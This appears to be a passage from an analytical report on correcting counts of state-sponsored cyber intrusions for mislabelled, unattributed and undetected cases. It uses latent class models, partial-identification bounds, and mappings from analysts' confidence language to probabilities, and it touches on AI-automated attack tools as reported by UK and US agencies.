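In all three rows, the firms appear to miss less than half as many state intrusions as they really do. Because the model underestimates the errors, it corrects too little, and its estimate stays too close to the labelled count. The estimate is too high when states carry out few intrusions and too low when they carry out many. In the middle row, the labelled count happens to be right, so the estimate of the true share is nearly right too. If two firms always copied the third, the three would never disagree, so the model would estimate their error rates as zero and return the labelled count uncorrected.

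Walter and Irwig describe a study by Vacek that found the same pattern for two tests in two populations. Positively related errors generally made the tests look more accurate than they were, while the prevalence estimate could be too high or too low. Related errors can also make a rater who doesn't share them look less accurate than they are. In the X-ray study, the second reader seemed less accurate than the other two, but Walter and Irwig note that the first and third might instead have been making the same mistakes. A security firm that often disagrees with the others could look unreliable for the same reason.

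Firms can make related errors without communicating. The "CyberCaliphate" messages at TV5Monde were visible to everyone, and a good false flag may fool several competent analysts at once. Clumsy intruders leave evidence that any firm would recognise. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence between tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The nearest equivalent in attribution might be a firm's malware analysis and a government's intercepted communications, provided that neither the firm nor the government had seen the other's conclusion.

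*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) offers a more reassuring result from medical research. In its simulations, an outside factor affected two tests at once, and ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. When there was bias, adding a term for the dependence worked well. But a factor that makes some cases harder for both tests usually creates weaker dependence than one rater copying another's answer.

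Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe two ways to allow for related errors. One adds a covariance to the probability that two raters give the same answer. For a state intrusion, the probability that both firms say "state" becomes

Se₁ × Se₂ + cov

If two firms each have a sensitivity of 0.80, the covariance can range from 0, when they are independent, to 0.16, when they always agree about state intrusions. In the copying example it is 0.08. A second covariance applies to non-state intrusions. The other approach gives each case an unobserved "intensity", such as the severity of an illness, that makes it easier or harder for every rater to classify. The covariance model seems better suited to copying, and the intensity model to false flags and clumsy intruders.

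Both approaches add unknowns, so researchers need at least four raters to estimate everything without priors. If they have fewer, they need priors, and Dendukuri and Joseph point out that the influence of those priors does not fade even with an infinite sample. A researcher with labels from two firms would need a prior for how often the firms copy each other as well as for how often they are wrong.

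With four firms, one could also test whether independence fits the data, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may fail to detect a problem. Estimation is also harder because investigators often decide whether to seek a second opinion after seeing the first. If a government examines only the intrusions that a firm has labelled "state", each new reviewer adds two unknown error rates but only one new frequency, so there are always too few frequencies to estimate the unknowns.

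For now, latent class models are probably more useful for comparing firms than for correcting a published count. To correct a count with one, researchers would need several firms to label the same random sample of intrusions, using the raw evidence and without seeing each other's answers.

### Can theories of state behaviour supply a prior?

Political science offers another possible source of outside information. In *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil (2016) argues that analysts too readily blame governments for the work of independent hackers, because many governments have a motive for any given attack. Canfil proposes first asking which governments had the opportunity and incentive to use outside hackers, and only then considering the forensic evidence. If that evidence points to a government that had both, the case against it is stronger, and if it points to one that did not, analysts should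 be more reluctant to accuse it.

In Canfil's model, a government's support for outside hackers depends on how closely their goals match its own, how much help they would need to succeed, and how valuable the operation is compared with the likely damage from getting caught. More help makes the hackers more effective but also makes the government easier to blame. Outsourcing is therefore most attractive when the hackers are skilled and sympathetic, and much less attractive when they are hostile or incompetent. Governments without their own experts are an exception, since they may hire mercenaries. Canfil concludes that states have reason to delegate in fewer situations than people usually assume.

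Chatham House (2026) notes that non-state actors appeal to Russia partly because few rules of international law apply directly to them. A prior that varied by country would therefore make sense.

The prior can greatly change the estimated probability of state involvement in a single case. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a "state" label raises that probability from 20% to the 80% calculated earlier. If the conditions for delegation were so poor that an analyst started from 5%, the same label would raise it to only 46%.

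But Canfil gives no probabilities, so someone would still have to decide whether poor conditions mean 5% or 15%. The theory also covers only delegation, so it is little help in estimating how often governments break in with their own staff. And it fits the working definition of a state intrusion badly. Canfil argues that when hackers are skilled and sympathetic, a government need only refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them. Under the working definition, that is toleration, so the intrusion counts as non-state. A high score on Canfil's conditions could therefore point to the cases that the definition excludes.

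Researchers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Analysts already consider political motives when they choose a label, as officials did when they suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case. If a researcher then adds a prior based on the same politics, the result will look more certain than it is.

Using the conditions as a filter would not necessarily improve a count either, because a filter that removes false alarms can also remove correct labels. Suppose it removed four of each from the hypothetical dataset with 32 correct "state" labels and 8 false alarms. Specificity would rise from 0.95 to 0.975, but the labelled count would fall from 40, the true number, to 32. Canfil's conditions would be more useful as a checklist for experts setting a prior for a particular country, provided that the experts give a range and that analysts assign the labels without seeing it.

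## What about intrusions that are unattributed, undetected or harder to label?

Suppose the analysts found 100 intrusions that they could not attribute to anyone, in addition to the 200 hypothetical intrusions with labels. Researchers who leave these 100 out of both the state share and the base rate are in effect making contradictory assumptions. For the state share, 40 out of 200, they assume that states also carried out 20% of the unlabelled intrusions, but for the base rate, 40 in 500 firm-years, they assume that states carried out none of them.

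### Worst-case bounds for missing labels

The economist Charles Manski suggested starting without either assumption. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews an example he used in 1989. A researcher interviews homeless people and wants to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. The researcher can calculate the figure twice, first assuming that none of the missing people found a home and then assuming that all of them did. The true figure must lie between these two results, which are called **worst-case bounds**.

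For intrusions, let *s* be the fraction of all intrusions that analysts label "state" and *u* the fraction that they cannot label. If the labels are right, then

*s* ≤ π ≤ *s* + *u*

With the extra 100 intrusions, *s* is 40/300 and *u* is 100/300, so the true share is between 0.13 and 0.47 and the base rate is between 0.08 and 0.28 per firm-year. *Skip sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008), a paper on survey design, shows that the distance between the bounds on the share is always *u*. Collecting data on more intrusions would not narrow the bounds unless analysts could label a larger fraction of them.

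The same calculation works for Mandiant's threat clusters, if espionage stands in for state involvement. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that 16% of clusters engaged in espionage and 41% were financially motivated, but it doesn't break down the other 43%. Dropping that remainder gives an espionage share of 28%, while the worst-case bounds run from 16% to 59%. The full report shows that only 37% of clusters had an unknown goal, so dropping those gives the 25% calculated earlier, and the upper bound falls to 53%.

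The share of clusters labelled as espionage doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the labels alone do not prove that the actual espionage share rose. In 2024, 8% of clusters were labelled as espionage and 55% as financially motivated, which puts the actual espionage share between 8% and 45%. This range overlaps with the one for 2025.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but abandoned them because the resulting ranges were often so conservative. To get a narrower range, researchers have to assume something about the unlabelled cases.

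The most common assumption is that labels are **missing at random**, meaning the unlabelled cases have the same state share as the labelled ones. This reduces the range to a single number, 25% for Mandiant's clusters. A weaker version assumes this only within groups of similar cases, such as intrusions in the same sector that began in the same way. Edwards and colleagues did this in their HIV example, using each woman's age, education, alcohol use and involvement in sex work to adjust for missing test results. The corrected prevalence rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. But as Molinari points out, the data cannot refute the assumption, because they contain nothing about the missing labels.

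Another option is to assume only that spies are at least as common among the unlabelled clusters as among the labelled ones. One might expect this because criminals usually reveal their motive when they ask for money. The bounds for Mandiant's clusters would then be 25% and 53%. However, some criminals specialise in breaking in and passing the access to someone else, and Mandiant found that 30% of its ransomware cases began with an earlier compromise. An investigator who catches one of these intruders early may see no sign of a motive, so the unlabelled clusters could include many criminals.

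A limit on how much the unknown and labelled clusters differ is easier to defend than an assumption about which group is more likely to be espionage. If the unknown clusters are between half and twice as likely to be espionage as the labelled ones, the espionage share is between 21% and 35%. The factor of two is a guess, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

It also helps to know why a label is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to HIV prevalence in Malawi. Suppose that 40 of the 100 unlabelled intrusions have no label because the victim couldn't afford an investigation, and the other 60 because the intruder erased the evidence. The victim's budget has little to do with who broke in, so it might be reasonable to assume that states carried out 20% of the 40, or 8. No similar assumption is safe for the 60, so the total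 is between 48 and 108 state intrusions out of 300, or 16% to 36%, compared with 13% to 47% before.

The best remedy is to investigate some of the unlabelled cases further. If analysts labelled half of them, the distance between the bounds would halve, whatever the new labels were. Mandiant could do something similar with old data by counting the clusters it could not classify in 2023 but has classified since.

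### Bounds for wrong labels

In 1995, Joel Horowitz and Manski extended the method to data with errors. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) developed a version that works directly with the probabilities of each kind of mistake, as the four-cell table does. For either version, the researcher needs only a limit on how common errors are, which is easier to defend than an exact rate when nobody has measured them.

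The limit can apply to all the labels together. If at most a fraction λ of them are wrong, then

*p* − λ ≤ π ≤ *p* + λ

With an error limit of 10%, up to 20 of the 200 labelled intrusions could have the wrong label. The true number of state intrusions could therefore be as low as 20, if all 20 errors are false alarms, or as high as 60, if all are misses.

The limit can also apply to each class separately. If analysts correctly label at least a fraction 1 − λ of state intrusions and at least the same fraction of the others, then

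(*p* − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ π ≤ *p*/(1 − λ)

With λ again at 10%, the range is 22 to 44 state intrusions. The upper limit drops this much because 20 misses among 60 state intrusions would mean analysts missed a third of them, which the second assumption rules out.

When the event is rare, the lower bound is often zero. Manski and Molinari applied both formulas to a 1990 survey of older American men, 7.3% of whom reported that they received help with bathing or showering. If up to 25% of the men answered wrongly, the true share was between 0 and 32%. If at least 75% of the men who received help and at least 75% of those who didn't answered correctly, it was between 0 and 9.7%. Both ranges include zero, so every report of receiving help could have been a mistake. The same would happen with a dataset of mostly ransomware in which analysts had labelled only a few intrusions "state".

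Sensitivity and specificity need separate limits because the "state" label's sensitivity is probably much lower than its specificity. A single λ would have to be 40% to allow for a sensitivity of 0.60, which would make the lower bound zero. With the ranges suggested earlier (0.60 to 0.90 for sensitivity, 0.90 to 0.99 for specificity), the Rogan-Gladen formula gives between 25 and 64 state intrusions. Unlike the Bayesian interval, this range does not depend on which values within the limits are most likely, and it does not account for chance variation.

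Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) combined the two kinds of bounds to estimate poverty rates from data with both missing and inaccurate incomes. For the hypothetical dataset, the bounds can simply be added. States carried out 25 to 64 of the labelled intrusions and 0 to 100 of the 100 unlabelled ones. The total is therefore 25 to 164 out of 300, or 8% to 55%, which gives a base rate of 0.05 to 0.33 per firm-year. Most of that range comes from the unlabelled cases, so in this example labelling more of them would narrow it more than measuring the error rates would.

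### Intrusions that nobody detects

State intrusions are probably under-represented among the ones that come to light, because spies have good reason to stay hidden, while extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid. Mandiant found that the attackers alerted the victim in 14% of all its 2025 investigations and in 44% of the ransomware cases. The median **dwell time**, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices, was 14 days overall but 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at companies under false identities.

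Correcting for this means dividing the number of intrusions in each group by that group's detection rate. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the Rogan-Gladen formula gave an estimate of 46 state intrusions and 154 others among the 200 labelled. Suppose that companies detect 40% of state intrusions and 90% of others. There would then be 115 state intrusions (46/0.40) and about 171 others (154/0.90) in total. The state share rises from 0.23 of detected intrusions to 0.40 of all intrusions.

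The order of the two corrections matters. Some of the 40 intrusions labelled "state" are really crimes, and companies detect crimes 90% of the time. A researcher who divided all 40 by 0.40 before correcting the labels would assume those crimes were as hard to detect as espionage, and would get a share of 0.48.

The detection rates in this example are invented. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate for state-sponsored intrusions when the rate for other intrusions stays at 90%.

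| Detection rate for state intrusions | State intrusions, detected or not | State share | Base rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 51 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 77 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 115 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 230 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Correcting the share requires only the ratio between the two detection rates, but estimating the base rate, or how often states break in, requires the detection rate for state intrusions itself. If companies detected 20% of state intrusions and 45% of others, the share would still be 0.40, but the base rate would double to 0.46.

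Delays in discovery alone would not produce a detection rate as low as 40% in a five-year study. Suppose that an undiscovered state intrusion has the same chance of discovery every day, that half are discovered within 122 days, and that break-ins are spread evenly over time. By the end of one year, companies would have discovered 58% of that year's state intrusions, compared with 94% of intrusions with a median time to discovery of 14 days. By the end of five years, the figures for the whole period would be 90% and 99%. For the rate to be 40%, many state intrusions would have to stay hidden for years or forever.

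Mandiant's median of 122 days leaves out every intrusion that nobody has discovered yet, and some of those it includes lasted much longer. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. By the time anyone noticed, the records of how the intruder got in were usually gone. Late discovery therefore makes an intrusion harder to label, and analysts may most often mislabel or fail to attribute the state intrusions that take longest to find.

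RAND (2024) is more pessimistic about detection in its study of how to prevent the theft of AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It reports that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

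The experts' testimony is about secrecy as much as detection, since somebody had noticed the attacks they described. Researchers who rely on public sources have to allow for both. If companies detect 40% of state intrusions and half of those become public, a public list will contain only 20% of all state intrusions. But the testimony applies to the most capable operations, and cheaper work such as i-Soon's email break-ins may come to light more often. Companies also discovered half of the espionage cases Mandiant investigated within about four months, which suggests that RAND's "years" is not typical of all espionage.

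Dividing by a detection rate works only if every kind of intrusion has some chance of being discovered. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes the same limit in drug research. Chemists discarded some compounds as unsafe before testing them fully, and reweighting the compounds they did test cannot recover the missing results. If the best-resourced operations are never found, their number cannot be estimated from the state intrusions that companies do find.

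Dunn and Beltran suggest that bounds may be better than a poorly supported estimate in such cases. The 100 unlabelled intrusions could add at most 100 to the state total. For undetected intrusions, the data provide only a lower bound, because there is no limit on how many went unnoticed.

Companies can measure how often they detect simulated break-ins by hiring testers, called red teams, to attack their systems. The testers know about every break-in they make, so a company can count how many its defenders missed. The resulting detection rate would probably be too high for intrusions by the most capable states, whose methods the testers may not know.

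### Error rates that differ between victims

**Differential misclassification** occurs when error rates differ between groups of cases, such as sectors or years. It makes error rates from famous cases hard to apply to other cases. In WannaCry and the attacks on TV5Monde and Bangladesh's central bank, some of the attackers worked hard to mislead investigators, which makes attribution less accurate. But several firms and governments spent months on each case, which makes it more accurate. A software company that loses some source code is likely to face a less elaborate deception and pay for a much shorter investigation.

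An error rate measured on hard cases can mislead when applied to other cases. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machinery, reviewers had a false positive rate of 58% on a set of the most difficult recordings. The study assumed lower rates for the rest of the data, using 15% to 30% for a group that mixed difficult and easier recordings and 5% to 10% for groups that were mostly clear. For the hypothetical dataset, 58% would be far above the maximum false alarm rate of 20% calculated earlier.

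The supplement to the paper by Edwards and colleagues describes a solution. Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula separately for each group, then average the corrected shares, weighted by group size.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 200 labelled intrusions were at AI developers and 150 at other technology firms, and that analysts labelled 20 in each group "state". Suppose also that sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, but specificity is 0.90 at AI developers, where criminals and spies want the same things, and 0.99 at the other firms, where most intruders demand a ransom.

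| | AI developers | Other technology firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Labelled "state" | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Corrected, each group with its own specificity | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| Corrected with 0.90 for both groups | 21 | 7 | 29 |
| Corrected with 0.99 for both groups | 25 | 23 | 48 |

Using the AI developers' specificity for everyone would remove about two thirds of the state intrusions from the estimate for the other firms. Using the other firms' specificity for everyone would change the total much less, but it would count three or four criminal intrusions at AI developers as state intrusions. An average specificity could give the right total and still be wrong for both groups, which matters to an individual firm because it belongs to only one of them.

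Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise, because each group is smaller. Even if the error rates are exactly right and the intrusions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI developers runs from about 12 to 31 state intrusions. Sensitivity may also differ between the groups. If governments take more care to disguise break-ins at AI developers, the correct figure for that group is higher than 21.

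### Do shared AI tools make the labels less reliable?

Error rates measured on intrusions from 2015 may also be out of date. Security firms have catalogued many more groups since then, which should make familiar intruders easier to recognise. But attackers have changed as well, especially in the second half of 2026.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software, originally meant for red teams, in which AI agents carry out the attack. The most prominent was Artex, and the NCSC named five others. It said the tools exploited familiar weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability, but worked faster and more cheaply than people.

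Cybercriminals and nation-states both use Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks, according to the FBI alert described in Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. A Chinese security engineer released Artex on GitHub in August 2026 and later removed it, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The FBI warns that it lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google about AI in general.

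The FBI has also published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical fingerprints associated with Artex, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The fingerprints can help a company recognise the tool, but they don't show who is using it, because anyone can download it.

A clue is useful for attribution only if it is more common among one type of attacker than the other. Suppose that states carry out 20% of intrusions, and that a certain tool is used in 50% of state intrusions and 5% of others. Finding the tool then raises the probability that a state was responsible from 20% to 71%. If the tool spreads until 40% of the other intrusions involve it, finding it raises the probability only to 24%. Analysts who still treat the tool as strong evidence of a state attacker will wrongly blame governments for many more intrusions. Those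 who stop using it as evidence will make fewer of these errors, but may miss more state intrusions or leave more cases unlabelled.

Motive may remain a more reliable clue than technical evidence. According to the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, even though it makes them faster and more efficient. An analyst can still ask whether the intruder demanded money or copied research. But losing the technical clues could lower sensitivity towards the 0.74 calculated earlier for an analyst who relies on an espionage motive alone.

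AI may change detection rates too. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The NCSC finds the current AI frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. If criminals use the noisy tools more than states do, the state share of detected intrusions will fall even if states break in as often as before.

Even if analysts remain as accurate as before, more AI-assisted crime will produce more false alarms. If AI tools doubled the 154 other intrusions estimated earlier to 308, while state intrusions stayed at 46, analysts with the same sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.95 would apply the "state" label about 48 times instead of 40. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give the correct estimate of 46 state intrusions.

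The correction would not account for an unnoticed fall in accuracy. If specificity dropped to 0.90 at the same time, analysts would apply the label about 63 times, and a researcher who still assumed 0.95 would estimate 70 state intrusions. State activity would seem to have risen by half even though there were no additional state intrusions. Researchers who compare 2026 with earlier years should therefore check a random sample of labels from each year, or at least use a wider range of specificities for intrusions since September.

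## How can "moderate confidence" be turned into a number?

Analysts often say how sure they are of an attribution. Mandiant, for example, expressed high confidence when it linked APT1 to the Chinese army. Researchers can use such statements to give each intrusion a **probabilistic weight**, *w*, the probability that a state carried it out. They can then add up the weights to estimate the number of state-sponsored intrusions. The weights are hard to choose because "moderate confidence" has no official probability.

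Many public attributions don't include a confidence level. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. A researcher would have to ask for the missing levels or guess them.

### Likelihood and confidence

In 1951, an official US estimate called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the intelligence officials responsible for the estimate, told a reader at the State Department that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour. The reader was startled, because he had thought the phrase meant something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

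In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. The other phrases were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Some colleagues laughed at his table of phrases and others attacked it, and Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt an agreed vocabulary.

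US intelligence agencies now have a similar scale, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
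| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, on matters such as annual training and the role of an ombuds, but kept the same scale. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes number 203 as the directive on analytic standards.

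The scale covers only **likelihood**, the probability that something is true or will happen. **Confidence** is a judgement about the basis for that probability, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive mentions "high confidence" as an example, but it does not define confidence levels or give them numbers.

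According to a National Intelligence University study that ODNI released in 2024, most agencies use the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagree about the criteria. All of them emphasize the quality of the sources most, while some also consider how many assumptions the analyst made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive the analyst. Analysts also seem to choose "moderate" by default. If so, "moderate confidence" may sometimes reflect an agency's habits more than the evidence in a particular case.

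According to *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), confidence can mean at least three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information might change the estimate. Each can vary independently of the probability. Suppose analysts have good evidence that spies and criminals use a certain tool equally often in similar cases. They might then be highly confident that the probability of state involvement is 50%. Converting their high confidence into a weight of 0.93 would be badly wrong for that intrusion.

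Confidence puts some limits on the probability. In an example from the National Intelligence University, analysts could reasonably judge with moderate confidence that the fictional country of Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. It would be nonsensical for them to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. This is a reason to give low-confidence attributions a less extreme weight, but it doesn't determine what the weight should be.

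Attributions often give a confidence level but no likelihood, as in "we assess with high confidence that this government was responsible". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises a US estimate on Iran's nuclear programme for expressing high confidence about what Iranian military entities had been doing until 2003 without giving a likelihood. The writer argues that a judgement about the past also needs a likelihood if the evidence leaves room for doubt. Almost every attribution is a judgement of this kind.

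### What security firms mean by confidence

Some security firms publish their own definitions. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts ODNI's approach and applies it to attribution. High confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps or assumptions, and a low potential for deception. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmented, dated or poorly corroborated, or that its sources are questionable. Sophos gives no probabilities and warns that even high-confidence judgements might be wrong.

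The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, also separates likelihood from confidence in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. It copies the likelihood scale from Directive 203 and defines confidence by the number, variety and reliability of the sources.

In a post about how Talos, the threat research group at the network company Cisco, communicates doubt, Olney sets low confidence at under 35%, moderate confidence at 35% to 69%, and high confidence at over 70%. But he treats confidence and likelihood as the same thing, so "low confidence" is equivalent to "unlikely" and "moderate confidence" to "likely". This causes a problem in one of his own examples, where Talos assessed "with moderate confidence" that it was "unlikely" that an attacker would have given up a certain capability without a replacement. Under these definitions, that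 would mean it was likely to be unlikely.

The same words can therefore call for very different weights. In Talos's table, low confidence that a state was responsible means a probability below 35%, so a state was probably not responsible. Low confidence from Sophos means that the evidence is poor, but Sophos might still consider a state the best explanation. A researcher who combines labels from several firms needs a separate mapping from labels to weights for each firm.

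Even likelihood terms have different meanings in different organisations. "Likely" means 55% to 80% in Directive 203, but 60% to 90% on a NATO scale reproduced in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Britain used the phrase "highly likely" when it blamed the Lazarus group for WannaCry. That phrase means more than 90% on the NATO scale and more than 70% on Talos's scale.

### How people read the terms

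Readers often don't interpret these terms as the official scales define them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. When participants saw only the words, their best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time. A link to the official table raised this only to 64%, partly because fewer than half of the participants given the link clicked on it. Putting the range in brackets next to the phrase raised the figure to 82%.

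Participants who saw "likely" in these statements took it to mean 73% on average, which is in the upper half of the official range. That is close to Kent's 75% for "probable", but individual readers' interpretations varied a lot.

Analysts don't necessarily follow the official definitions either. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) presents a scale based on how a small group of Canadian analysts interpreted the terms, which was then checked with British analysts. Wintle and colleagues report that the Canadian group's interpretations did not match the official scales. A researcher choosing weights needs to know what the people who wrote the attributions meant, so it would be better to survey those analysts than to copy numbers from a table.

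Fewer studies have looked at confidence levels. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. The confidence terms shifted people's probability estimates more than they changed the width of the range people considered plausible, although in principle lower confidence should widen that range without necessarily moving its centre. Analysts confused confidence with probability just as other participants did. Translating "high confidence" into a high probability therefore reflects how many people read the term, and might reflect what some analysts mean by it, despite the official distinction.

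The person who converts the words into numbers can add another bias. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. These estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, which suggests that they were partly recording their own opinions. Someone who already suspects China of an intrusion may read more certainty into a vague report that blames China. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the weight for each phrase before they look at the cases.

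### How accurate are analysts' probabilities?

Adding up weights works only if they are **calibrated**, meaning that states carried out about 75% of the intrusions with a weight of 0.75. Nobody appears to have tested this for attribution. The closest large test, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), used 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit had given each forecast a numerical probability, and experts later determined whether the event had happened.

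The analysts did well. In 94% of cases they were on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence: events that they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events that they considered unlikely happened less often. The forecast probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes then made every forecast more extreme with the formula

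*t* = *f*ᵃ / [*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ]

where *f* is the original probability and *t* the adjusted one. With *a* set to 2.2, the value that fitted these forecasts best, the typical difference fell to 4.2 points. A forecast of 75% became about 92%.

They also found, more relevantly for counting, that the average forecast was within about 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that happened. Adding up the 1,514 probabilities would therefore have predicted the total number of events to within about 10. The analysts' underconfidence about likely events offset their underconfidence about unlikely ones. A sum of weights can be accurate even when the individual weights are not, as long as the errors cancel out, but they might not cancel out in a dataset where most intrusions are probably criminal.

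Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and found that the forecasts were also well calibrated but underconfident.

A much larger survey found the opposite bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly students at four defence colleges, to judge whether statements about international affairs were true. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. A random subset used words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Most officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

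The officials also tended to lean toward whichever answer the question suggested. Some were asked how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others were asked the reverse. Across 280 questions of this type, the two average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%, so each was about 5 points too high. If analysts had the same bias when asked "Was this a state?", the weights for 200 intrusions would add up to about 10 too many state intrusions. Asking for the probabilities of a state and a non-state intruder together, and requiring them to add up to 100%, would make this mistake harder to make.

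The Canadian analysts wrote reports on their own subject and were accountable for them, while the officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly and without research. A published attribution is more like the Canadian work in these respects. But Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted in *Judging political judgment* that the Canadian results were typical. Nearly all the forecasts covered less than a year, and many questions may have been easy, since more than half of the forecasts were almost perfect.

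Forecasts are a poor guide to attribution for other reasons too. Forecasters usually find out what happened and can learn from their mistakes, while an analyst who wrongly calls an intrusion criminal may never find out. Mandel and Barnes left out the roughly 20% of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, but in attribution most outcomes are ambiguous. Intruders can also plant evidence to mislead investigators, which is rarely a concern when forecasting an election. The survey resembles attribution more closely in that most of its questions concerned existing facts, but the officials had no case evidence to examine.

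The direction of the bias in attribution is therefore unknown, and a correction in the wrong direction could make the weights worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly argues that training analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident if they weren't overconfident to begin with.

### Adding up the weights

If the weights are calibrated, the expected number of state intrusions is their sum:

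Expected number = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

An intrusion with a weight of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a state intrusion. Suppose analysts had high confidence in 15 of the 40 hypothetical "state" labels, moderate in 15 and low in 10. The weights in this table are illustrative.

| Label | Intrusions | Weight | Expected state intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State", high confidence | 15 | 0.93 | 13.95 |
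| "State", moderate confidence | 15 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| "State", low confidence | 10 | 0.55 | 5.50 |
| "Criminal" | 160 | 0.08 | 12.80 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **43.50** |

The first two weights are Kent's numbers for "almost certain" and "probable". Using them for confidence levels is an assumption, because Kent was writing about likelihood. The third is based on the assumption that analysts who choose the label "state" consider state involvement slightly more likely than not. The weight for "criminal" allows for state intrusions that analysts mistook for crime.

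The 40 "state" labels contribute 30.7 state intrusions, and the 160 "criminal" labels contribute another 12.8. The estimated share is 43.5/200, or 0.22, and the base rate is 0.087 per firm-year. Leaving out the "criminal" labels would mean assuming they were all right, and would lower the estimate to 30.7 intrusions. Researchers who count only attributions made with at least moderate confidence make the same assumption, and also treat the 30 labels they keep as certain.

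The next table shows how the total changes with the mapping.

| Mapping | High | Moderate | Low | "Criminal" | State intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
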